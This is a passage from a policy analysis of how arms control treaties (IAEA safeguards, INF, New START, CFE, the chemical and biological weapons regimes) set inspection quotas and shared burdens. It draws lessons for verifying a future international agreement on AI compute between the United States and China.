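The symbolism still mattered to the other members 30 years later. In the 1990s the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. According to the State Department's analysis of the American version, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, many countries without nuclear weapons urged the United States to accept the protocol too, because it was the idea's strongest advocate. The United States agreed, but its version has a national security exclusion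 that lets it refuse inspectors access. The Arms Control Association notes that all five weapon states now have such protocols.

### Limits on routine inspection

West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries also won limits on the inspections themselves. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the standard text for countries without nuclear weapons. It requires routine inspections to be as few, short and light as effective safeguards allow, and it sets a ceiling for each type of facility.

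| Type of facility | Most routine inspection allowed in a year |
|---|---|
| Any facility with no more than 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 inspector days |
| Plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E inspector days, or 450 if that is higher |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × √E inspector days |

E is the amount of nuclear material the plant holds or the amount it processes in a year, whichever is greater, measured in effective kilograms. This unit gives more weight to material more useful for weapons. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, as do 625 kilograms of ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 4%. The original text states the limits in man-years of 300 days, so the 50 days for a reactor is one-sixth of a man-year.

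A plutonium plant with 400 effective kilograms has a ceiling of 600 inspector days a year, which is 30 times the square root of 400. If the plant grows to 1,600 effective kilograms, the ceiling rises to only 1,200 days. The square root favours large plants, much as the OPCW's points formula favours countries with many chemical sites. But the nuclear rules, unlike the chemical ones, set no maximum for a whole country, so one that builds ten more reactors can receive up to 500 more inspector days a year. The IAEA can also divide the total for reactors and stores unevenly among them, and a country that thinks inspections are too concentrated on certain facilities can ask for consultations.

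The IAEA stays far below the ceilings. In 2018 its inspectors spent 1,179 days at 219 power reactors in Taiwan and the 67 countries with the lightest inspection regime, where the formula would have allowed 10,950. Canada, with 34 facilities of various kinds, had 837 inspector days, about half of what the formula allows for 34 reactors. India and China regularly reach the chemical cap, but the nuclear ceilings seem to have served mainly to reassure countries that were deciding whether to join.

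Several other provisions address the fear of spying. During routine inspections, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in a facility and see only specified records. The host country can reject individual inspectors and send officials to accompany the rest. If the country considers a design especially sensitive, the IAEA must be willing to examine the documents on the country's premises, without taking copies. Inspectors normally give a day's or a week's notice, depending on the facility, but may make some visits unannounced.

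INFCIRC/153 also requires the IAEA to use instruments where it can, which reduces the need for people on site. By the end of 2018, the IAEA had 1,563 cameras in operation or ready for use at 277 facilities, and 137 facilities were sending data directly to its headquarters in Vienna. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compared the verification methods of 33 arms control treaties and found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as countries that inspect each other directly.

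### Fewer visits for a good record

Inspections originally concentrated on declared facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite being inspected, which led governments to strengthen the system, mainly through the Additional Protocol. The protocol increased the burden by opening more places to inspectors, but it also gave countries a way to reduce the number of routine visits.

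The reduction works in stages. A country first brings the protocol into force. The IAEA then examines its whole nuclear programme, using the country's declarations, inspection results, satellite images and other information. If it finds no sign of diverted material or hidden activity, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It can then introduce "integrated safeguards", under which it inspects declared facilities less intensively.

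In 2018 the IAEA had drawn this conclusion for 70 countries and was applying integrated safeguards in 67 of them. The European Union's diplomatic service reported in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) that 75 countries had the conclusion for 2025 and another 63 were still under evaluation. A country can lose the conclusion through no fault of its own. The IAEA could not renew it for Ukraine because the war kept inspectors from checking some of the country's declared material.

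A good safeguards record reduces a country's inspection burden but does not remove it. Taiwan and the 67 countries under integrated safeguards, a lighter inspection regime, received about two-thirds of all IAEA inspections in 2018. The 67 include Japan, Canada and Germany, whose nuclear industries are so large that they receive many visits even under this regime. Twenty-nine of the 67 received no inspections that year.

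### Where the inspections go

The IAEA keeps its country-by-country figures for governments, but they sometimes get out. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported that the 2012 edition of the annual safeguards report leaked within a day of the start of the board meeting that was to discuss it. The 2018 edition leaked too. Apart from Iran, these were the countries on which the IAEA spent the most:

| Country | Places under safeguards | Inspections | Coverage rate | Share of all inspections | Share of days in the field | Cost (€ million) |
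|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 324 | 311 | 96% | 14% | 21% | 18.6 |
| Canada | 42 | 240 | 571% | 11% | 11% | 12.4 |
| Germany | 148 | 182 | 123% | 8% | 5% | 6.8 |
| South Korea | 48 | 69 | 144% | 3% | 4% | 4.9 |
| Ukraine | 45 | 57 | 127% | 3% | 3% | 4.1 |
| World | 1,314 | 2,195 | 167% | 100% | 100% | 123.5 |

Japan, Canada and Germany together received a third of all inspections. The worldwide coverage rate for nuclear sites was about 40 times the OPCW's rate for chemical sites in 2024. However, many of the nuclear sites are minor ones that inspectors seldom visit, while they visit some large plants many times a year.

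The number of sites in a country is a poor guide to its inspection burden. Canada had fewer than a third as many sites as Germany but received more inspections, partly because operators refuel Canada's reactors while they are running. Most other reactors shut down for refuelling, so inspectors can seal the core and come back later, but in Canada fuel moves in and out all year. Under an AI treaty, a data centre whose operator constantly adds and replaces chips could similarly need more visits than one whose hardware stays the same.

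Safeguards in Iran cost the IAEA's regular budget €17 million in 2018, almost as much as those in Japan. Voluntary contributions paid another €5.1 million for checks under the 2015 nuclear deal, for a total of €22 million, more than for any other country. In a note that the IAEA circulated for it in 2020, Iran made its case with a decade of statistics on its inspections, inspector days and share of verification costs.

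Iran's share has since fallen sharply. The IAEA stopped all its fieldwork there in February 2026 because of the military conflict, and by early June it had carried out only one inspection since, at the Bushehr power station (IAEA, 2026). Total activity worldwide changed little between 2018, when the IAEA reported 3,011 visits of all kinds, and 2024, when it reported more than 3,000 at over 1,300 places.

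### Who pays

A country's payments to the IAEA don't depend on how often it is inspected. Under INFCIRC/153, a member country pays its own costs, such as escorts and record-keeping, and the IAEA pays for its inspectors. The IAEA does so mainly from its regular budget, to which members contribute roughly according to their wealth, with a discount for poorer countries on the safeguards part.

The United States therefore pays a lot for inspections that mostly take place elsewhere. In 2018 it contributed about a quarter of the regular budget and €20.4 million of the €29.9 million in voluntary money for safeguards, or 68%. Together these contributions made up about a third of the funding, although the United States had perhaps one facility under inspection. The inspected countries bear the burden of visits and the risk to their secrets, but they don't also have to pay for the inspectorate. As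 a result, the IAEA depends on its largest donor, especially for new equipment and methods. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* acknowledges that such improvements increasingly rely on voluntary contributions.

Under an AI agreement with the same rules, the United States would probably be both the largest contributor and the most inspected country, and it could reasonably ask to contribute less or be inspected less.

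### Why the inequality has lasted

This very uneven system has worked for about half a century, and some of the countries that once objected now defend it. Japan organises a group of countries that promotes the Additional Protocol, according to its Permanent Mission in Vienna. One reason for this support is that the burden turned out to be light. Japan has one of the world's largest nuclear industries, yet its 1,375 inspector days in 2018 amounted to the work of fewer than five people. Inspected countries also benefit because they can buy reactors and fuel more easily and have some assurance that their neighbours are not secretly building bombs.

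The distribution of power also helped, because the countries that wanted the treaty most were the ones it exempted, and they could put pressure on the rest. They also have power over enforcement. The IAEA's board can report a country that breaks its safeguards agreement to the UN Security Council (US Department of Energy, 2021), where the five recognised weapon states are the permanent members and each has a veto.

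In an AI agreement, most inspections would fall on the United States and China, which both have a veto. Other countries would have much less power to make them accept inspectors or to punish them for refusing. Baker argues that the secrecy problem looks manageable because nearly all countries have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are. That is encouraging about the technical side of inspection, but most of those countries were not military superpowers, and the five that had nuclear weapons kept the right to choose what to show. The US-Russian missile treaties, under which each side inspected the other, are a better precedent for intrusive inspection of a superpower.

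Voluntary offers would also be a poor way to inspect the leading AI powers. The nuclear system can leave most American reactors unchecked because its purpose is to stop other countries from getting the bomb. An agreement to limit frontier AI would require inspections in the countries with the most chips. If those countries could choose which data centres to list, they could leave out the most important ones.

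The idea might work better the other way round. Countries with little frontier compute could invite a few inspections that the agreement did not strictly require, to show the United States and China that everyone accepts the same rules. These inspections need not cost much, as the €4.6 million that the IAEA spent on safeguards in Britain, France and China in 2018 suggests. But they would do little to even out the number of visits, and the United States and China might not value the gesture much.

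## Missile and conventional arms treaties: equal and proportional quotas

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven, and they never agreed on a number. In 1987 the two countries finally agreed to inspect each other's missile bases, under a treaty that gave both sides the same annual quota of surprise visits.

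### Three inspections or seven

The number of inspections mattered because seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion in the Soviet Union from an earthquake, and only a visit could settle which it was. The National Security Archive (2003) traces the early American figure of 20 inspections a year to the idea of sampling 20% of unidentified events. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Arthur Dean (1963), the chief American negotiator, recounts explaining the same rule to the Soviets. Soviet scientists claimed there were no more than 60 unidentified events a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, which could raise the number to 20. Dean then said that better detection research would let Washington settle for closer to eight to ten.

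Suppose five of 60 unidentified events in a year were secret tests, and inspectors picked events at random. Three inspections would have a 23% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 47% chance. The Americans would have picked the most suspicious events, so the real odds would have been better. Dean also had a practical objection to a very small quota: the United States would always want to keep an inspection in reserve, so out of two or three a year it could use only one.

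A misunderstanding made matters worse. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history of the talks, the Soviets apparently concluded from two conversations with Dean in late 1962 that the United States would accept two to four inspections. Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy in December to accept this "offer". Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and his aide agreed, but no interpreter had been present.

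By spring the two sides were close on the number. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five. An April 1963 newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a new American and British offer of a fixed total, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years. That is just over four a year, about one more than Khrushchev had offered.

The two sides were much further apart on what an inspection would involve. The State Department's *Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18*, a cable of instructions to the American negotiators, proposed teams of 20 people, 14 of them American or British. A team could spend six weeks searching up to 500 square kilometres, partly by low-flying helicopter, and could then ask to drill, which might take another three to six months. Even without drilling, seven six-week visits would have put foreign teams on Soviet soil for up to 42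 weeks of the year. The Soviets could have closed sensitive defence buildings to the inspectors, and the same rules would have applied in America. They also disagreed about how many automatic seismic stations each country should host. The Soviets again offered three, and the Americans wanted seven.

Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies, and he later wrote in his memoirs that they would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, had guessed as much in a July 1962 message, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three inspections. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, report that he compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. Ten days later the negotiators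 had finished a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses the episode as a warning for AI agreements. Daley argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and that neither came from seismology. That seems right about the final numbers, although the American one began as a sampling rule. The dispute also shows that negotiators can spend months on the number of visits when the inspected country actually objects to what the inspectors will see.

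### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846. Richter calls this reciprocity of results, since the two sides gave up different numbers but both ended with none.

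The INF Treaty gave the two sides equal quotas of short-notice inspections for 13 years. The quotas below come from the text published by the Reagan Library (1987). *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, lists 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones, and the coverage rates use these counts.

| Years of the treaty | Inspections per side per year | Total per side | Coverage rate, Soviet sites | Coverage rate, American sites |
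|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 20 | 60 | 15% | 65% |
| 4 to 8 | 15 | 75 | 12% | 48% |
| 9 to 13 | 10 | 50 | 8% | 32% |
| All 13 | | 185 | | |

Equal quotas made an American site about four times as likely as a Soviet one to receive a surprise inspection. The quota fell as the missiles were eliminated, but inspectors could still return to closed bases to check that they had stayed closed.

For each visit, up to ten inspectors landed at an agreed airport, such as Moscow or Washington, and named the site they wanted to see only after they arrived. The host then had nine hours to get them there, and the inspection lasted up to 24 hours. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* records that both sides used all 60 of their short-notice inspections in the first three years.

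Other types of inspection had no equal quota. Each side could check every listed site at the start, watch the other destroy its missiles, and visit each base when it closed. The Soviets had the larger arsenal, so they received more of these inspections. *European Security and the Future of the INF Treaty* (Meier, 2018) reports 851 inspections between 1988 and 2001, 60% of them by the United States. The Americans therefore made about 510 inspections and the Soviets about 340. If both sides used their full quotas of 185 surprise visits, the Americans made about 325 other inspections and the Soviets about 155. The burden was equal for the surprise visits, which continued for 13 years, and roughly proportional to arsenal size for the work of destroying the missiles, most of which ended after three years.

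The treaty also let each side station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one factory. The Americans went to Votkinsk, in the Urals region, where the Soviets had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled a permitted missile with a similar-looking stage. The United States had no comparable factory, so the Soviets were allowed to monitor a former rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. Although there was much more to watch at Votkinsk, both countries would lose the right to monitor if, after the second year, neither assembled missiles with a stage resembling a banned missile's for 12 months.

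The permitted missile, the SS-25, caused another problem because it travelled in a sealed canister that could have hidden an SS-20. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one, so the two gave off different patterns of neutrons. In 1989 American inspectors took reference measurements at one base of each type. On later visits they measured the canisters from outside, and if a reading differed from the reference by more than 50%, the Soviets had to open that canister. Inspectors could also pick one at random to be opened. They could therefore check one narrow fact without learning much about the missile's design, and an AI inspector would want to check a model's weights in roughly the same way.

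Five European countries that hosted American missiles also had to admit Soviet inspectors, although they were not parties to the treaty. They had to keep escorts ready at short notice and approve flight plans within 90 minutes. To protect them, the treaty barred either side from using more than half its annual quota of short-notice inspections in any one host country. Countries that host American-owned data centres might want a similar limit.

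### New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited long-range nuclear weapons, of which the two countries had roughly equal numbers. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year, divided into two types:

- Ten Type One inspections went to bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could count the warheads on a missile.
- Eight Type Two inspections went to places with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage sites, or checked that the other side had converted or eliminated weapons as it claimed.

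START I, an earlier treaty, had allowed 28 inspections, and critics saw the drop to 18 as a weakness. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation answered that inspectors now had 35 sites to cover, all in Russia, down from 70 across four former Soviet countries. The ratio of inspections to sites therefore rose from 40% to 51%. A Type One inspection also covered what had taken two inspections under START I, and counting each one twice raises the ratio to 80%. The number of visits is a poor measure of how much inspectors learn or how much a host reveals.

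Both countries used almost all of their inspection quotas. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reports that each side conducted 18 inspections in 2011. By the spring of 2020, the two sides had conducted 328 in total, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. Nine years at the annual maximum of 18 per side would have produced 324.

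Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, arguing that Western sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. This was a complaint about reciprocity, though Russia may have had other motives during its war in Ukraine. When President Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023, he gave broader reasons, citing American support for Ukraine and Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases. He said it was absurd to expect Russia to admit inspectors in those conditions. The United States then withheld data of its own and revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

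New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals, and neither country inspects the other's.

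### Why equal quotas suited both sides

Equal inspection quotas were easy to defend at home. An American president could tell the Senate that the Soviets had to accept the same intrusions as the Americans, and a Soviet leader could give his generals the same assurance about the Americans. Negotiators also didn't have to settle which country was less trustworthy or whose missiles were more dangerous.

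The United States had fewer than half as many INF missiles as the Soviet Union, but Meier notes that American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could have reached Moscow within eight minutes. The Soviets therefore had good reason to want 20 inspections a year of a small American force. The Americans wanted to see inside a closed country and had been asking for on-site inspection for more than 30 years. Both sides gained something they valued, so neither needed the number of inspections to match the size of the arsenals.

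Reciprocity also helped with enforcement. If one country obstructed an inspection, the other could do the same within days. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that when the Russians declared an inspection, the Americans would declare their own about a day later. The two countries had no outside inspectorate, which is common for bilateral treaties. Those in the sample that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time.

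This arrangement is weak because either side can end it. When one country obstructs the other's inspectors, the other soon does the same, as happened in 2022 and 2023. INF inspections, by contrast, ended because the right to conduct them expired in 2001, so the United States had no quota left to use when it accused Russia in 2014 of developing a banned cruise missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019. Russia had complained since about 2007 that the treaty was unfair, but this had little to do with inspections. It objected that several of its neighbours could have the missiles it was banned from having.

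### Quotas in proportion to forces

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, used proportional quotas. It limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Equal quotas would have made little sense for 22 countries of very different sizes, because Luxembourg would have had to accept as many inspections as the Soviet Union.

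Each country instead declared its "objects of verification", mostly military units of about regiment or brigade size that held equipment limited by the treaty, along with depots and similar sites. Its passive quota was the number of inspections it had to accept at declared sites, set at 20% of its objects of verification during the first 120 days, 10% a year while countries were destroying surplus equipment, and 15% a year after a final round of checks. No country had to accept more than half of its quota from any one inspecting country. A separate quota covered challenge inspections.

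If one country has 400 objects of verification and another has 80, a 15% quota requires the larger country to accept 60 inspections a year and the smaller one 12. Each object has the same chance of a visit. A single rival can make at most 30 of the 60 visits to the larger country. If the two countries split the same 72 inspections equally, each accepts 36, and coverage falls to 9% in the larger country and rises to 45% in the smaller one.

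| | Objects of verification | Inspections at 15% | Coverage rate | Inspections if equal | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger country | 400 | 60 | 15% | 36 | 9% |
| Smaller country | 80 | 12 | 15% | 36 | 45% |

The proportional rule had no cap per country, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the number of inspections a country had to accept kept rising with the size of its army. The rule also modestly rewarded countries for cutting their forces, since fewer units meant fewer inspections.

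Each inspection counted against the quota of the country that owned the forces, so a visit to an American unit in Germany counted against the American quota, although Germany had to help host it. The treaty area included Russia's heartland but no American territory. The United States therefore had to accept proportional inspection only for the part of its army that was in Europe. This makes the treaty a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears, because proportional inspection of data centres would take place mainly on American soil.

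Russia stopped implementing the treaty in 2007 and formally withdrew in November 2023. Its stated reasons in 2007 were mostly about the balance of forces. Former Warsaw Pact countries had joined NATO, but the treaty still counted them in the old eastern group. NATO members had not ratified the 1999 revision because they wanted Russian troops to leave Georgia and Moldova first. The Baltic states had no limits, and the United States was planning bases in Bulgaria and Romania. Russia also objected to limits on the forces it could keep in its own northern and southern border regions.

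The size of Russia's inspection quota was not among those reasons. NATO's growth made inspection more one-sided, since allies had little reason to inspect one another and nearly everyone wanted to inspect Russia. But the passive quota kept the number of visits from rising with the number of interested countries. Complaints about the inspections themselves were more prominent under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. Russia and the United States each accused the other of misusing the treaty for spying.

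### Whether the United States and China could do the same

Reciprocal inspection worked between Washington and Moscow because they had similar standing, the weapons were easy to count, and each wanted to see something the other had. The United States and China only partly meet these conditions.

The United States and China are clearly the two leading AI powers, but the United States has roughly five to seven times as much AI computing power on its territory. The imbalance under the INF Treaty was not much smaller. The Soviets had over four times as many sites as the Americans and accepted the same quota, so unequal holdings alone would not rule out equal quotas for US and Chinese data centres. A more serious difference is that the INF Treaty eliminated the missiles it covered, so neither side kept an advantage in them. An agreement that only slowed or monitored AI development would leave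 the United States ahead, and China might see inspection as a way of keeping it behind.

Daley argues that the missile treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable and about equal. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to give its rival early warning of what it was doing. He thinks monitoring is most plausible when neither country can be sure its lead will last.

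A missile is banned or permitted because of what it is, so INF inspectors could usually check one with tape measures, scales and cameras. Chips are easy to count, but a count doesn't show how they are being used, and the same rack may train a dangerous model one week and answer customers' questions the next. AI inspectors would need a test like the neutron test for missile canisters, one that shows whether a computation is allowed without revealing much else. Nobody has yet shown that such a test would work against a government determined to evade it.

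Washington would like inspections to provide a reliable count of China's chips. China can already find most large American sites from outside, so it would gain more from learning what American laboratories are training, which is also the information those laboratories most want to protect. China might be as reluctant as Khrushchev was to reveal a weak position, particularly if it has fewer working chips than Washington fears.

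China also stayed outside the US-Russian treaties. It has hosted many chemical inspectors, but they were international officials, and accepting an American military team would be a bigger step. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) links Beijing's resistance to a three-way nuclear treaty with the smaller size of China's arsenal. China could make the same objection about computing power. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in November that Trump, Xi and Putin had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but that falls far short of agreeing to admit inspectors.

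Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections gradually. In 1986 they joined 33 other countries in an agreement to allow inspections of large military exercises. Only five inspections took place under it in 1987, one of them American, according to Harahan. The INF Treaty followed, with hundreds of visits to bases for a single class of missile. Baker notes that the two countries accepted inspections of these missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones. The United States and China could likewise begin with a few visits to less sensitive data centres, but AI is advancing so quickly that they may not have the five years that passed between the 1986 agreement and START I.

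## American industry: inspections accepted in 1997 and refused in 2001

The missile and army treaties mostly opened military sites to inspectors. Chemical and biological inspections also reach private companies, as AI inspections would. In April 1997 the United States, which had one of the world's largest chemical industries, agreed to let international inspectors into its chemical plants. In July 2001 it rejected a draft protocol (a supplementary treaty) that would have sent them to its biological laboratories and vaccine plants. The draft limited random visits to seven per country each year.

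### The Senate vote

In September 1996, supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention postponed a Senate vote they expected to lose. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the Convention by 74 to 26, seven votes more than necessary. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favour. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2004) gives the ratification date as 25 April, four days before the Convention took effect.

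Three former defence secretaries, including Donald Rumsfeld, had testified against the Convention, and a fourth, Dick Cheney, had opposed it in a letter. They argued that it could not be verified, that the most dangerous countries would stay out or cheat, and that inspectors would learn American companies' secrets.

The companies themselves were less worried. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the country's industrial chemicals, lobbied for approval. It had advised the negotiators for years and its members had hosted trial inspections, so they knew roughly what a visit would involve. West German manufacturers in the 1960s had feared that inspection would put them at a disadvantage, but American chemical companies in 1997 would be at a disadvantage if the United States stayed out. From its fourth year, the Convention would bar member countries from trading Schedule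 2 chemicals with non-members, which the association estimated could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports.

### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a government safety inspector needs a warrant if a business owner refuses entry. The inspector can get one without evidence of wrongdoing by showing that the site was chosen under a neutral plan. Routine chemical inspections easily meet that standard. Challenge inspections are more difficult because they single out one site based on a foreign government's suspicion, which might not persuade an American judge to issue a warrant.

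The Senate dealt with this in one of the 28 conditions it attached to its approval. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant, the kind that safety inspectors use. If the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant supported by probable cause. The Convention partly allows for this by letting a country take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it grants access. In principle, though, a judge could block an inspection that the OPCW had a right to carry out.

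Another condition barred the government from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. The Senate also voted down five proposed conditions, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify first. Senators were therefore willing to accept inspectors before their main rival did, as long as the inspectors' powers were limited.

### The power to refuse

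In October 1998, Congress passed the law implementing the Convention. The law repeated the ban on sending samples abroad and added that the president may refuse a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests.

Under the Convention, a country that faces a challenge inspection can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors enter, but it has to let them in. American negotiators had pressed for strong inspection powers. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who chaired a group of scientists that campaigned for stronger controls on biological weapons, recalls in *Allergic Reaction* that President George H. W. Bush had insisted on challenge inspections "anytime, anywhere".

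Critics, among them Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, warned that other countries would claim the same exemptions. If Iran or Russia refused an inspection on security grounds, the United States could hardly object. The OPCW sends samples to laboratories it has approved in several countries, so that nobody has to trust the host country's own chemists. The American sample ban allowed only American laboratories to analyse American samples, and a country with something to hide could adopt the same ban.

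The president's power to refuse inspections has done little actual damage so far. No member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, so no president has had to decide whether to refuse one. Such a power would matter more in an AI agreement. The Senate demanded it for chemical plants and would probably demand it for data centres that train models for the military, and China would then want it too. Each country could then close the sites that the other most wanted to inspect.

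The law also reassured companies that chemical inspections would not lead to fines for unrelated violations, such as unsafe wiring. Ambassador Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator on chemical and biological weapons, told a congressional hearing in July 2001 that American officials who accompany the inspectors may not report what they observe to American regulators (House Committee on Government Reform, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, 2002).

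American companies were late to share the burden of inspections. The US government did not publish the regulations specifying which chemicals and plants they had to declare until 30 December 1999 (Federal Register 1999). By then, inspectors had been visiting companies in other member countries for more than two years.

### What the biological protocol would have required

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to fill this gap, through a body called the Ad Hoc Group. By early 2001 their draft contained around 1,400 pairs of square brackets marking disputed words, according to *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001). The group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, then wrote a 210-page "composite text" with a compromise on every dispute, and said he had meant it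 to make all the delegations unhappy.

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, describe what each country would have declared every year:

- its programme of defence against biological weapons, and the main sites involved
- laboratories with the highest level of biological containment
- laboratories one level down, if they had more than 100 square metres of working area and either made vaccines or genetically modified dangerous organisms on the protocol's list
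- certain other work with listed organisms and toxins, and with plant diseases
- vaccine plants and some other production sites

The rules left out many smaller sites. In a large biodefence programme, for example, a site generally had to be declared only if it did certain kinds of research and had more than 15 staff or used 15 person-years of work. Rissanen reports fears that this would treat countries with large and small programmes unequally, because a country with no site of that size had to declare much smaller ones.

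A new organisation with about 250 employees would have made three types of visit. Random "transparency" visits would have checked whether a site matched its declaration. Assistance visits would have gone to countries that asked for help, and clarification visits would have dealt with doubts about a declaration.

| | Limit in the composite text |
|---|---|
| All visits worldwide | 120 a year |
| Random visits worldwide | 60 to 90 a year |
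| Assistance visits worldwide | 6 to 30 a year |
| Random visits to one country | At most 7 a year, and at least 2 every five years if it had declared sites |
| Random visits to one site | At most 3 every five years |

The rule would have made a country's chance of a random visit proportional to its number of declared sites, subject to a cap for each country and a guaranteed minimum. The cap was far stricter than the chemical limit of 20.

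The visits would also have been unintrusive. According to Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, the host would have had 14 days' notice of a team of no more than four people. Only the host could operate the cameras, and it would have received copies of everything the team collected and decided which parts of the site the visitors saw. The visitors could not take samples, and according to Rissanen, their report could not mention that the host had refused them access.

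The protocol would also have allowed challenge inspections, which it called investigations. Investigating a particular facility would have required a majority vote in the organisation's 51-member council. The team could have had up to 25 people and stayed for 84 hours, but the host would again have had the final say on access.

### The American share

Nobody published a count of the sites each country would have declared. A typical European country would have had only tens. The United States had a far larger economy than any European country, with almost a third of the world's output in 2001, and it led the world in biotechnology. Mahley said the American biodefence programme was the most extensive that any participant had described. A reasonable guess is that the United States had between a quarter and a third of the world's declarable sites, although the exemptions for large biodefence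 programmes and drug makers could have lowered that share.

With a share in that range, the United States would have received 15 to 30 random visits a year under a purely proportional rule. The cap would have cut this to seven, or 8% to 12% of the world total. It would have reduced the number of US visits even if the country had only an eighth of the sites.

If the United States had declared 140 sites, seven visits a year would have covered 5% of them. A country with two declared sites would have had a coverage rate of at least 20%. Under the composite text, a laboratory in a small country would therefore have been much more likely to be inspected than an American one, as is the case for chemical plants under the chemical cap.

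### Mahley's case against the protocol

When Mahley testified to Congress on 10 July 2001, the new administration of George W. Bush had not announced its decision on the protocol. He concentrated on the harm the protocol could do. In his written testimony, which the State Department published in International Information Programs' *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), he said that information about biodefence could give an attacker a "roadmap" to American weaknesses. He told the hearing that if, for example, one declaration identified a laboratory as part of the biodefence programme and another listed the organisms it handled, anyone who combined them could see which diseases the country was preparing for and choose a different one.

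Mahley also feared that inspections could expose trade secrets. Developing a drug is expensive, partly because so many attempts fail, and a competitor that learned how a successful company made its product could avoid much of that expense. Mahley acknowledged that the draft already let the host control access and banned sampling during random visits, but he thought these protections could only reduce the risk.

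On 25 July he told the Ad Hoc Group in Geneva that the United States would not support the text "even with changes". The full statement is in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001). This time he argued mainly that the protocol would bring little benefit. Chemical weapon ingredients come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, he said, so inspectors can list the plants and visit them regularly. But he said almost any sizeable biological facility could be used to make weapons. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list was always changing.

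The protocol would therefore have covered a small sample of relevant sites, and visitors would have seen a small sample of those. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites that could make biological weapons, declares 50 and receives four random visits a year. On average, each of the 1,000 has a 0.4% chance of a visit in any year. A government that meant to cheat could avoid random visits entirely by using one of the 950 undeclared sites.

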